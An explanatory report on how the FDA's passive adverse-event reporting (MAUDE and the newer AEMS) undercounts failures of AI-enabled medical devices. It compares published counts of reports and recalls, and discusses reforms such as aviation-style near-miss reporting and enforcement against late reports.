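# What passive adverse event reporting misses when the product is an algorithm

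## How adverse event reporting is supposed to work

Adverse event reporting is one of the main ways regulators learn that a medicine or medical device already on sale is harming people. Someone who suspects that a product contributed to a death, an injury or a failure sends the regulator a written account, and staff look for patterns across many such reports. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), puts reports about devices into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency receives over two million device reports a year, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, and its files hold about 2.9 million device records for 2025, compared with about 53,000 for 1999.

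The FDA built this system for physical devices such as stents and hip implants (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). The agency later extended it to software inside larger machines, and then to software that is itself a medical device. By August 2024 it had authorised 950 devices that use artificial intelligence (AI) or machine learning.

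Suppose a hospital uses one of these products to check chest scans for lung nodules, small spots that sometimes turn out to be cancer. The software misses a patient's nodule, the radiologist passes the scan as clear, and the patient goes home. Nobody has a reason to report the miss, because the patient feels well and has been told the scan was clear, and neither the radiologist nor the manufacturer knows there was a nodule. If a tumour shows up two years later, the doctor who treats it may never open the old scan. A doctor who does open it will see what looks like an ordinary human oversight, since radiologists also miss nodules when they work without software.

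Babic and colleagues describe a real case that did reach MAUDE. In January 2019, a patient had a HeartFlow Analysis, which estimates blood flow in the arteries of the heart from a scan, and the result was negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain and had a CT scan. Unlike the nodule case, this one had a symptom that brought the patient back and a second test to compare with the first.

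### Waiting for reports and going to look

Passive surveillance is safety monitoring that relies on people to notice and report problems. In active surveillance, investigators look for problems in a defined group of patients or uses without waiting for reports. For the lung software, this might mean taking every chest scan it analyzed in 2024, checking which patients were diagnosed with cancer by 2026, and counting the cancers the software missed. Investigators could then calculate a rate of missed cancers, which they can't do from passive surveillance because it provides only a count of reports, with no known denominator.

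In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA calls MAUDE a "passive surveillance system" and warns that reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens or what caused it. It gives four reasons: people underreport events, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified that the device was at fault, and the agency lacks information on how often devices are used. Without the number of uses as a denominator, a count of reports cannot be converted into a rate. The FDA therefore tells readers not to use the reports to estimate rates, track rates over time or compare devices.

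Passive reporting can be voluntary or compulsory. A manufacturer that must file a report within 30 days is still part of a passive system, because the 30 days start only when the company learns of a problem, and the duty to report does not itself require the company to look for problems.

Some arrangements fall between passive reporting and active surveillance. The FDA launched MedSun in 2002, and according to the FDA (2026) the programme now takes device reports from over 300 clinical facilities that work with the agency to detect and understand problems. These facilities still have to notice a problem before they can report it, though they have presumably had more encouragement to look than the average hospital. The agency has also let some manufacturers file reports using information from patient registries, electronic health records or insurance claims, and MAUDE marks those reports with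 their own exemption number. A report in a passive database can therefore come from a deliberate search, although most of the system does not work that way.

### Who must report, and what

The federal rules cover deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A death or serious injury falls under the rules if a device may have caused or contributed to it. "Contributed" covers failure, poor design, bad manufacture, misleading labelling and user error, so the rules can still apply when a radiologist trusts software too much.

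A reportable malfunction is a failure to perform as intended that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it harmed no one the first time. In principle, this category should cover the missed nodule, since a missed cancer can lead to serious injury.

It can be hard to say whether an algorithm has performed "as intended", because no detection software finds every nodule. A product with a known sensitivity of 90% correctly identifies nine in ten of the people who have the disease. When it misses the tenth, the company could argue in good faith that the product performed as labeled and did not malfunction. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's idea of a malfunction doesn't easily cover other problems either. An algorithm may do badly in a population unlike the one it was trained on, give very different answers for similar patients, or work well overall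 but poorly for one racial group.

Some parties have heavier reporting duties than others. The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains who sends what to whom. Federal regulations set the deadlines for companies, in *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* and *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, both on the eCFR (the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations). Hospitals and other facilities have ten days to report, according to the compliance-software firm Greenlight Guru.

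| Who | Death | Serious injury | Reportable malfunction | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 days in urgent cases |
| Importer | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | No duty | 10 days |
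| Clinician, patient or consumer | May report | May report | May report | None |

A user facility is a hospital, a nursing home, an ambulatory surgical centre, or an outpatient clinic for diagnosis or treatment, but not a doctor's private office. These facilities have had reporting duties since November 1991, according to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A 1992 law gave them and the companies a single definition of serious injury.

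Most errors by clinical software would first be noticed in hospitals, which have the least duty to report them. If staff catch a wrong output before it hurts anyone, the hospital does not have to tell the FDA or the manufacturer. The manufacturer does have a duty to report malfunctions, but it may never learn of one that the hospital doesn't report.

A manufacturer must file a 5-day report when an event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Under the regulations, the manufacturer can recognise that need from any information, including an analysis of trends. This is one of the few places where the rules mention the kind of evidence that would expose a flawed algorithm, because a trend can show up in data even when no single case looks odd. But the deadline applies only once someone has done the analysis and noticed the problem.

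Reporting duties begin when an organisation becomes aware of a reportable event. Under eCFR's *Medical Device Reporting*, this happens when one of its employees has acquired information that reasonably suggests such an event. A manufacturer must then investigate the event, evaluate its cause, and report whatever it can learn by contacting the hospital, searching its own records or testing the device. It must explain any gaps and send a supplement if the missing facts turn up later. The rules let a company file a report and deny that its device was to blame. Some manufacturers also have exemptions that let them summarise many events in a single filing. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes this practice as continuing after the FDA said it had ended.

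Drug reporting is also passive, but it collects different information. According to the FDA, its drug database, long known as FAERS (the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System), holds adverse events, medication errors and complaints about product quality that led to an adverse event. Reporters code what happened to the patient in a standard medical vocabulary. Device reporters code the patient's problem too, but they also have to say what went wrong with the device, and they can report a malfunction that hurt nobody, which has no real equivalent for a pill. In principle, the device rules suit software better than the drug rules would, because they allow reports of errors that harmed nobody, but they still depend on a person recognising the error.

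### The reporting chain

The path from an error to a report has several steps, and a case can drop out at each one. A simple formula puts them in order:

expected reports = uses × chance of an error × chance that someone notices it × chance that someone traces it to the product × chance that someone reports it

"Uses" is the denominator, meaning the number of scans the software read or the number of patients who took the drug. The chance of an error is the share of uses in which the output was wrong in a way that could matter to the patient. For a drug, the equivalent of an error is an adverse reaction. The chance of noticing is the share of errors that anybody recognises, whether on the day or years afterwards. The chance of tracing is the share of noticed errors that someone connects to the product, instead of blaming the disease, the radiologist or bad luck. The last term is the share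 of traced errors that someone writes up and sends in.

This example uses invented numbers to show how errors drop out at each step before a report reaches the FDA. Suppose the lung software reads 200,000 scans in a year and makes a consequential error in 1% of them, or 2,000 errors. If people notice one in ten, 200 remain. If they trace a quarter of those to the software, 50 remain, and if they report one in ten of those, the FDA receives five reports.

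The number of reports is five quantities multiplied together, so nobody can work out the most important one, the chance of an error, from the total alone. Five reports would look reassuring, but the agency would also receive five if the software were twice as error-prone and clinicians were half as likely to notice. If a newspaper story made doctors twice as alert, the count would rise to ten with no change in the software.

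In the formula, the duty to report affects the last term, the share of traced errors that get reported. The manufacturer's duty to investigate helps with tracing once it receives a case, but the reporting rules do very little to help people notice errors. Even if every hospital and company in the example obeyed the law perfectly and reported every traced error, the FDA would receive 50 reports for 2,000 errors.

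The formula is a simplification because it counts only true errors and counts each one once. The FDA also accepts reports of suspected errors, some of which will turn out to have nothing to do with the device. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer all report the same event, the FDA's files will contain four records of it. Real totals can therefore be higher than the formula's answer as well as lower. Later sections compare the formula's terms with evidence, beginning with the reports the FDA has received on AI devices.

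### What changed in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace several older databases. The FDA said there were seven of these, which together received about six million reports a year and cost roughly $37 million a year to run. AEMS covered drugs, vaccines and cosmetics first. According to the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, the agency renamed FAERS as AEMS once it had added the vaccine reports and begun processing new reports in real time. MAUDE was due to move into AEMS by the end of May.

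That date slipped. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements*, its schedule for companies that file device reports electronically, moved the switch to 27 July, after an outage of several days. It is unclear whether the switch was completed, and the FDA appears not to have confirmed that it was. In late September the schedule still listed the switch as upcoming, and *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of announcements from the FDA's device centre, had no notice of completion as of 24 September. MAUDE was evidently still running in August, when The Capitol Forum published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), and openFDA, the FDA's public data feed, was still serving device reports in September.

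The main benefit of AEMS for people who study devices is easier access to reports. MAUDE's search page covers the last ten years and returns at most 500 results at a time, though the FDA also offers bulk downloads. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized*, expects AEMS to include device data back to 1986 and to let users sort and chart it. Reports should also be published faster, but the improvement for devices is smaller than the FDA's announcement might suggest. The agency compared real-time publication with quarterly updates, which was the schedule for drug reports, whereas MAUDE was already updated monthly.

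Morgan Lewis notes that the launch did not change the requirements for submitting device reports, the electronic format, or the filing address. The FDA still warns on its AEMS page that the system contains duplicate and incomplete reports, that the contents are unverified, and that users cannot calculate rates from them. The agency hopes that greater openness will encourage people to submit fuller reports. It might, and that would help with the last step of the reporting chain, but a radiologist who has not noticed a missed nodule would still have nothing to report.

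The rules may still change for devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate these devices, including how to monitor them after they reach the market.

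## What the FDA's reports on AI devices contain

MAUDE has no field for whether a device uses AI. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in most of the regulators' databases they examined. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI-enabled devices, which its staff compile by hand. To study reports about AI, researchers have to match each product on that list, or on one they draw up themselves, to records in MAUDE. Several teams have done this since 2023, and their totals range from 266 to 1,401 reports.

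These numbers are small for a database that receives over two million reports a year. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* counts 6,930 reports on one class of heart catheter between December 2023 and April 2026, nearly five times the largest total for AI devices. Doctors often notice immediately when a catheter goes wrong inside the heart, so the gap does not mean that AI devices fail less often.

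### What the reports describe

The earliest analysis covers reports from January 2015 to October 2021. Its researchers took 508 products that other publications had listed as using AI and searched MAUDE for them by approval number and name. They then dropped any product whose approval documents and marketing gave no sign of machine learning. That left 266 reports on 25 devices. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, or 69%.

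Problems with data input accounted for 82% of the 266 reports. In nearly all of these cases, the machine had captured no data, rather than bad data such as a blurred scan or a mistyped number. A scanner arm moved without a command, a part broke or overheated, or a scan stopped halfway through. The researchers attributed only 25 reports, about 9%, to an algorithm's error, such as a wrong estimate of blood flow in the heart or an insulin dose that looked too high.

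In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) found actual harm in 16% of the 266 reports and a near miss in 4%. Only 18 reports (7%) described a problem with how somebody used the device, but harm was about four times as common in these (10 of 18) as in reports about the device itself (33 of 248). Five of the 18 came from people who had a heart attack while their home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect irregular heartbeats but was not meant to detect heart attacks.

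That ratio is based on 18 reports, and the reporting rules probably inflate it. The duty to report malfunctions brings harmless ones into MAUDE, but it doesn't cover harmless user errors, so the user errors in MAUDE are disproportionately ones that hurt someone.

Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports submitted over almost seven years, and hospitals and other user facilities filed 11. The remaining 14 came from volunteers, a group that includes every clinician and patient who chose to report.

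Babic and colleagues studied a longer period, from 2010 to 2023. They linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports. A laboratory machine from bioMérieux that identifies microbes had 319, mostly for naming the wrong organism, and the Dario Blood Glucose Monitoring System, which consumers buy for themselves, had 275, mainly for incorrect readings. Babic and colleagues warn against treating either product as unusually bad, because both companies may be more careful about reporting than their competitors.

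According to the paper, more than 98% of the AI reports came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The paper's own breakdown doesn't support the first figure. The FDA gives each type of device a three-letter product code, and the four codes with the most reports account for 776 of the 943 AI reports, or 82%. Four devices can't have more reports than the four largest codes combined. The reports are certainly concentrated in a few products, but it is doubtful that they are more concentrated than reports on other devices.

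Neither analysis shows how often the AI itself was at fault. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports on AI devices and judged that 25.2% were possibly related to the AI. Another 34.5% contained too little information to tell whether the AI had played any part.

The largest total comes from Reuters, which counted 1,401 reports on AI devices for its February 2026 article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The total includes disputed reports about a surgical navigation system called TruDi. Of the 1,401 reports, 115 (about 8%) mentioned software or algorithms.

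The 8%, 9% and 25% figures measure different things, and none is a rate of algorithmic error. The 8% figure is Reuters' count of mentions, which could miss a nurse's report that "the device gave a wrong reading" because it describes a possible software error without using the word. The 9% figure covers cases where researchers picked the algorithm as the main cause. For the 25% figure, Handley and colleagues asked only whether the AI might have been involved.

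### Software with no hardware attached

Much of what these analyses found is about machines that happen to contain AI. The lung-nodule software in the earlier example is different because it has no hardware to jam or overheat. In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health looked only at stand-alone software and found very little.

Ten product codes, covering 244 devices on the US market, had no adverse event reports or recalls. The devices include 83 that flag urgent scans for a radiologist, 32 that look for signs of cancer and nine that help find abnormalities on lung CT scans. Most of the other codes had a single report.

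Three codes had more than 100 reports each, and two of them seem to have had so many because the manufacturers looked for problems themselves. The maker of RayStation, a program for planning radiotherapy, reported small issues with its own product more than 90 times. HeartFlow, whose blood-flow analysis appeared in the January 2019 case, reviews its results internally and reports possible false negatives to the FDA. Both companies made errors more likely to be noticed, which increased the number of reports. A hospital comparing products by report count would have rated both companies' products lower as a result.

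Hardian Health considers three explanations for the codes with no reports: nobody uses the software, the software never fails, or nobody reports the failures. It favours the last because US radiologists have adopted these tools quickly and will readily describe the tools' mistakes. That is plausible, but the article includes no survey of radiologists or count of how often they use each product. Babic and colleagues had also already found two reports, one of them coded as an injury, under a supposedly empty code, the one for software that flags urgent scans.

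### What the records leave out

When a report does reach MAUDE, much of it may be blank. Babic and colleagues checked four fields in their 943 reports and compared them with the same fields in device reports in general. They counted a field as missing if it was empty or contained "No information".

| Field | Missing in AI device reports | Missing in device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
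| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% looks like a mistake, because the paper lists 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", a total of 610 out of 943, or 65%. The AI reports still do worse than the others on that field and on the remaining three.

These gaps matter more for an algorithm than for a hip implant, because an algorithm's accuracy can depend heavily on where and on whom it is used. Suppose the lung software does badly on scans from one brand of scanner, and three hospitals that own one each report a missed nodule. If the location is blank in every report, the FDA can't use that field to see what the three cases have in common.

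AI may not be the reason for the gaps. Dario's glucose monitor, which people use to test their blood at home, supplied 29% of the 943 reports. These users have no hospital to name and are unlikely to be health professionals. In one report, the company noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot the problem with its staff, and in another it had tried several times to reach the user and got no reply. Babic and colleagues did not compare AI products with similar products that don't use AI, such as one home glucose meter with another, which would have been a fairer test.

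The fields that people do fill in can mislead. Reporters labeled 857 of the AI events (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Malfunctions made up 77% of reports on devices without AI. Both deaths involved Dario users, and each written account either indicated that the death was unrelated to the monitor or gave no sign that the monitor was involved. The HeartFlow case was labeled an injury, although the company later blamed one of its human analysts.

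Apart from those three labels, MAUDE has no field for how serious an event was. If a laboratory machine misidentifies a microbe, the patient may get the wrong antibiotic and die, or a technician may catch the mistake within minutes. Babic and colleagues could not tell from the records which had happened. The number of reports does not indicate severity either. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely, had only two reports in 14 years, but both described emergency alerts that never reached their intended recipients. Some faults, such as risk scores that run too high across a whole group of patients, have no label at all.

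A researcher can recover some of this by reading the written accounts one by one, as in the 266-report analysis, but that becomes impractical with thousands of records. Ong and colleagues tried to automate the reading with language-processing software and found that it was not accurate enough. They tried this while working on the systematic review planned in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, which covers the United States, the European Union and Australia.

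### Why the totals disagree

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 reports on 36 of 691 devices, roughly half as many reports as Babic and colleagues found. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted devices with reports rather than individual reports, and found 52 out of 903.

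| Analysis | Period | How reports were matched to devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest analysis | Reports from January 2015 to October 2021 | Approval number, then manufacturer and product name, then a check for machine learning | 266 reports on 25 devices |
| Handley and colleagues | Published 2024 | – | 429 reports, 25.2% possibly related to AI |
| Babic and colleagues | Reports from 2010 to 2023 | FDA clearance files combined with the FDA's AI list | 943 reports for a set of 823 devices |
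| Lin and colleagues | Devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023, searched in November 2024 | Clearance number | 489 reports on 36 of 691 devices |
| Reuters | Published February 2026 | – | 1,401 reports, 115 mentioning software or algorithms |
| Ren and colleagues | Reports up to August 2024 | Manufacturer and product name | 52 of 903 devices with a report |
| Hardian Health | Undated | The company's own regulatory database, stand-alone software only | No reports or recalls for 244 devices in ten product codes |

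The figures differ partly because they were collected at different times. The FDA's list grew from 950 devices in August 2024 to just over 1,500 by the time of Hardian Health's count. Newer products have also had less time to accumulate reports. In the data from Lin and colleagues, 7.1% of devices cleared before 2021 had at least one report, compared with 2.0% of those cleared later.

A larger source of disagreement is what counts as an AI device. Ong and colleagues say the FDA's threshold for putting a product on its list is unclear, and after reading the documents for some listed products, they doubted that those products belonged there. In many countries the manufacturer decides whether to call a device AI-enabled, and it may have marketing reasons to do so. The 266-report analysis excluded five products with more than 1,000 search results each because none could be confirmed to use machine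 learning. One of them had 11,848 results. If all of those were genuine reports, including that product alone would have made the total more than 40 times as large.

Matching reports to devices also introduces errors. A clearance number is precise, but the earliest analysis found that few reports could be linked to one, so a search by number alone will miss many. A search by name finds more but depends on spelling, and it fails when a company is sold or a product is renamed. It can also return too many reports. TruDi had been on sale for about three years before it gained machine learning, so a search for its name would return reports from before and after the change.

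Software updates cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had changed software version at least once. If a report doesn't give the version, the reader can't know which algorithm made the error.

As a result, two teams counting reports under the same product codes got different totals. Babic and colleagues found 101 reports for HeartFlow's type of software and Hardian Health later found 137, possibly because more had been filed by then. For a broad category of image-processing software, the count rose from 11 to 106. But for software that predicts a patient's vital signs, it fell from seven to one. The passage of time can't explain that drop, so the teams must have matched reports differently or disagreed about which products were stand-alone AI.

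Even if every report were matched to the right device, the number of reports would not reliably show the number of events. Ren and colleagues found that 552 of the 903 devices they studied were eligible for summary reporting of malfunctions, so one record might represent many failures. The law firm Epstein Becker Green adds that relatively few AI devices have clearance outside radiology, so a handful of reports can noticeably change the results in those fields.

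None of the totals is the correct one, and the rise from 266 to 1,401 is not reliable evidence of a trend. Two more modest findings hold despite the differences in method: only about one AI device in twenty has any report that researchers can match to it (5.2% for Lin and colleagues, 5.8% for Ren and colleagues), and a few products account for most of the reports.

### Recalled devices that had no report

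A low number of reports could mean there is little to report. One way to check is to look at devices that turned out to have a fault. The FDA keeps a separate database of recalls, in which a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the laws the agency enforces. If adverse event reports were a good warning system, most recalled devices should have some.

Ren and colleagues ran this check on 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. They took the list of devices and their recalls from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. They searched MAUDE for each manufacturer and product name, then regulators' websites in 18 European countries for field safety notices, the letters companies send when they correct a problem. They found neither a report nor a notice for 826 of the devices.

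Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. Of these, 22 were among the 826 with nothing on file, and another seven had a European notice but no report in MAUDE, the US database. So 29 of the 43 recalled devices, or 67%, had no MAUDE report.

Those figures depend on matching by name, which would miss any report that called the product by an old name or by the name of the scanner it runs on. But Lin and colleagues matched by clearance number and got almost the same result. Of the 40 recalled devices in their sample, 26 (65%) had no report. The agreement is not conclusive, because the two studies share many devices and each method can miss reports, but it makes it less likely that the gap comes only from mismatched names.

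So an outside analyst who used either method to watch MAUDE would have had no warning about roughly two-thirds of the recalled devices. Some reports surely exist that neither search could find. The lack of reports also doesn't prove that patients were hurt without anyone noticing, because a company's engineers may have found the fault in testing and fixed it before it affected a patient. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to find out how the company learned of the problem in each of the 22 recalls.

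The same caution applies to the 826 devices. Some may be excellent, some may hardly be in use, and others may be making errors that nobody has spotted. Without a denominator, we can't tell these cases apart.

Devices with a MAUDE report are much more likely to have been recalled than devices without one. In the figures from Ren and colleagues, companies had recalled 27% of the devices with a report and 3% of those without. Lin and colleagues found 39% and 4%. But the reports may not have come first. Both teams recorded only whether a device had a report by the end of the study, and a recall can itself prompt customers and manufacturers to file reports.

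### What the recalls were for

Recall records cite software problems much more often than adverse event reports do. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by the root cause the manufacturer stated. Software design was the cause of 42%, compared with 7% of recalls for other 510(k) devices. Manufacturers were still investigating the cause of another 23%.

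Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, classified recalls by what went wrong for the user. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Of the recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 14 were for physical hazards. But in the 266 adverse event reports, moving arms and broken parts were far more common than wrong results.

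Companies may find software faults through their own checks, while the people who use the devices notice and report the mechanical ones. That would fit the reporting chain, because anyone can see that a scanner arm has moved, but a wrong measurement looks like any other number. The comparison is rough because the recalls and the reports cover different devices and periods, and the teams used different categories.

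Recalls attributed to "software" also seldom involve a bad prediction by the AI. Lin and colleagues give an example for each of the 40 recalled devices in their study, and most of the software faults are ordinary bugs. One program could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans, and another displayed images back to front. Only one entry cites low sensitivity, which would lead to missed nodules.

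The studies reach different conclusions about human error because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues used the cause that the manufacturer gave for each recall, and found that use error was the root cause of just two out of 162. Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with use were the most frequent trigger for recalls, but they looked at whether a device had ever had a report or safety notice with a code for a usage problem, which 12 of the recalled devices had. That shows an association between usage problems and recalls, but not that the problems led to the recalls. Their estimate is also imprecise. Devices with a usage problem had about 3.3 times the hazard of recall, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) from 0.97 to 10.71.

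The study's clearest result is that devices combining software with a machine were recalled more often than software alone. Companies had recalled 29 of the 239 combined devices, but only 14 of the 664 that were software alone. After adjusting for other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that the hazard of recall was 4.45 times as high for the combined devices as for stand-alone software (interval 1.92 to 10.66). Stand-alone software is therefore rare in both the recall data and the adverse event reports. It may well be safer in some respects, since it can't cause burns or crushing injuries, but recalls, like reports, begin only after somebody has found a fault.

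Devices tested before sale seem less likely to be recalled, although the evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients or their data. They also found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate found in earlier research on all 510(k) devices. Ren and colleagues found a weaker link. Devices with no available information about a clinical study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect.

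A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the figures from Lee and colleagues, but did not identify an error. Counting recalls has some of the same problems as counting reports. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so a single fault that affected several products, or led to several recall numbers, counts more than once.

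Recall data also have a gap specific to software, because a company that finds a fault in an algorithm can often correct it in the next update. With a faulty hip implant, it would have to get the implants back or warn the surgeons. Lee and colleagues excluded updates that were not labelled as recalls. If nobody outside the company noticed a fault before it was corrected, it could be missing from both databases.

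## The case for repairing the reporting system

The FDA could fill some of the gaps in its thin record on AI devices with better reporting forms and firmer deadlines, without a new kind of regulation. Reports are good at describing events that nobody had planned to study, and these changes would build on that strength.

A manufacturer can begin investigating some faults from a single good report. One recalled program, for example, could bring up the wrong patient's scans. A radiologist who sees this once can describe it in a paragraph, and the manufacturer can start looking for the bug without knowing how often it happens. The rules also cover dangerous malfunctions that did no harm, so the fault can be reported before anyone is hurt.

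Reports can also show how people really use a device. Five people reported that their home heart monitors had missed a heart attack. The monitors were not meant to detect heart attacks, but their owners seem to have expected them to, and a test of accuracy would not have revealed that. Babic and colleagues found another example among the reports on Dario's glucose monitor, where a user got a false result from an expired cartridge of test strips, a problem that testing with fresh strips would not reveal.

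Clinical AI also seems to produce plenty of near misses. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 1,469 patient visits at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes while 48 did not. The clinicians involved are the people most likely to know what kept the other 48 out of the notes, which would be useful to learn. But reviewers found these cases by going through the visits, so the study doesn't show that the clinicians would have reported them.

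### How aviation collects near misses

The best-known system for reporting near misses is in aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

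The Aviation Safety Reporting System started in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, so pilots, controllers and mechanics report to an organisation that cannot punish them. NASA's analysts read the reports, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. They remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

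Pilots also benefit from reporting. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report with NASA within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the past five years. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

A similar system for clinical AI would give more people a reason to report. Suppose a radiologist almost accepts a false all-clear from the lung software, then looks again and finds the nodule. The radiologist currently has no duty to tell the FDA, and an honest account might raise awkward questions at work. With some protection, the radiologist could explain why the output was so convincing, a detail that a manufacturer reporting the story second-hand is less likely to include.

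Aviation's system also accepts general safety concerns, so a reporter doesn't have to decide whether something counts as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that today's device rules would miss, in which emergency doctors find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it. They have no reason to report it as a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the FDA learns that it doesn't work in practice.

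Copying aviation would have drawbacks, though. Removing identifying details protects the reporter but can also remove the clue that connects several cases. For example, an analyst can't link missed nodules to one brand of scanner if the reports omit the brand. A medical system could keep the product, software version and equipment but remove the names of the hospital and staff, although unusual equipment might still identify a small hospital.

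Pilots also tend to know when they have nearly crashed, whereas a radiologist who accepts a false all-clear and goes on to the next scan doesn't know that anything happened. Legal protection won't lead radiologists to report errors they haven't noticed.

Even in aviation, people can report a hazard for years without anyone fixing it. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had reported close encounters with helicopters there since at least 2011. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, later counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. It counted them using aircraft position data, which was available whether or not anyone had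 filed a report.

### Late reports

Some defects in device reporting are violations of existing rules. Alexander Everhart of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues studied 4,432,548 reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date each company said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), 71% of the reports met the 30-day deadline, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took more than 180 days.

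BMJ Group says over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total includes 685,094 with missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether those were late. About 600,000 are known to have been late, or 16% of the reports with usable dates. These late reports include 1,004 reports of deaths.

Three companies sent more than half of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). A single glucose monitor accounted for 7% of late reports. Its on-time reports arrived steadily throughout the study, but all its late ones arrived in the month its manufacturer recalled the device. Anyone watching the database for an early warning would not have had the full count until the recall was under way.

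Everhart's team suggests that the FDA use the enforcement powers it already has, which range from product seizure to criminal prosecution. The agency or an outside group could also regularly publish a list of the worst offenders. More than half of the late reports came from three companies, so pressure on a few firms could greatly reduce late reporting.

The study doesn't give separate figures for AI devices, so reports about them may be more or less punctual than the rest. Delay could be especially damaging to software reports, because a company may have replaced the faulty version by the time the FDA hears about it. But some delays may come from companies checking what happened. Babic and colleagues want an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report, which would improve accuracy but make a 30-day deadline harder to meet. The current rules avoid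 this conflict by letting a company file what it knows and send a supplement later.

### Summary reports

Rules could also limit how much companies leave out when they combine events. From 1999 until April 2019, the FDA ran the Alternative Summary Reporting Program, under which some manufacturers sent quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that the programme took in more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017, and that the public could not see the records. The FDA has since put them online.

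The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended the programme. Kenner reports that a November 2026 study in *The BMJ* found the agency had continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public. Some of these reports wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the count. A separate public programme, described in Medtech Insight's *Final Guidance Details FDA's Summary Reporting Program*, allows makers of many low-risk devices to summarise malfunctions every quarter.

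The 12,000 missing events are few for a database of MAUDE's size. The lack of detail in the summaries is probably a bigger problem. In 57% of them, the company chose a code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem, and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" for the device problem. Some of those codes may be accurate, since a patient can have a bad outcome with a device that worked properly.

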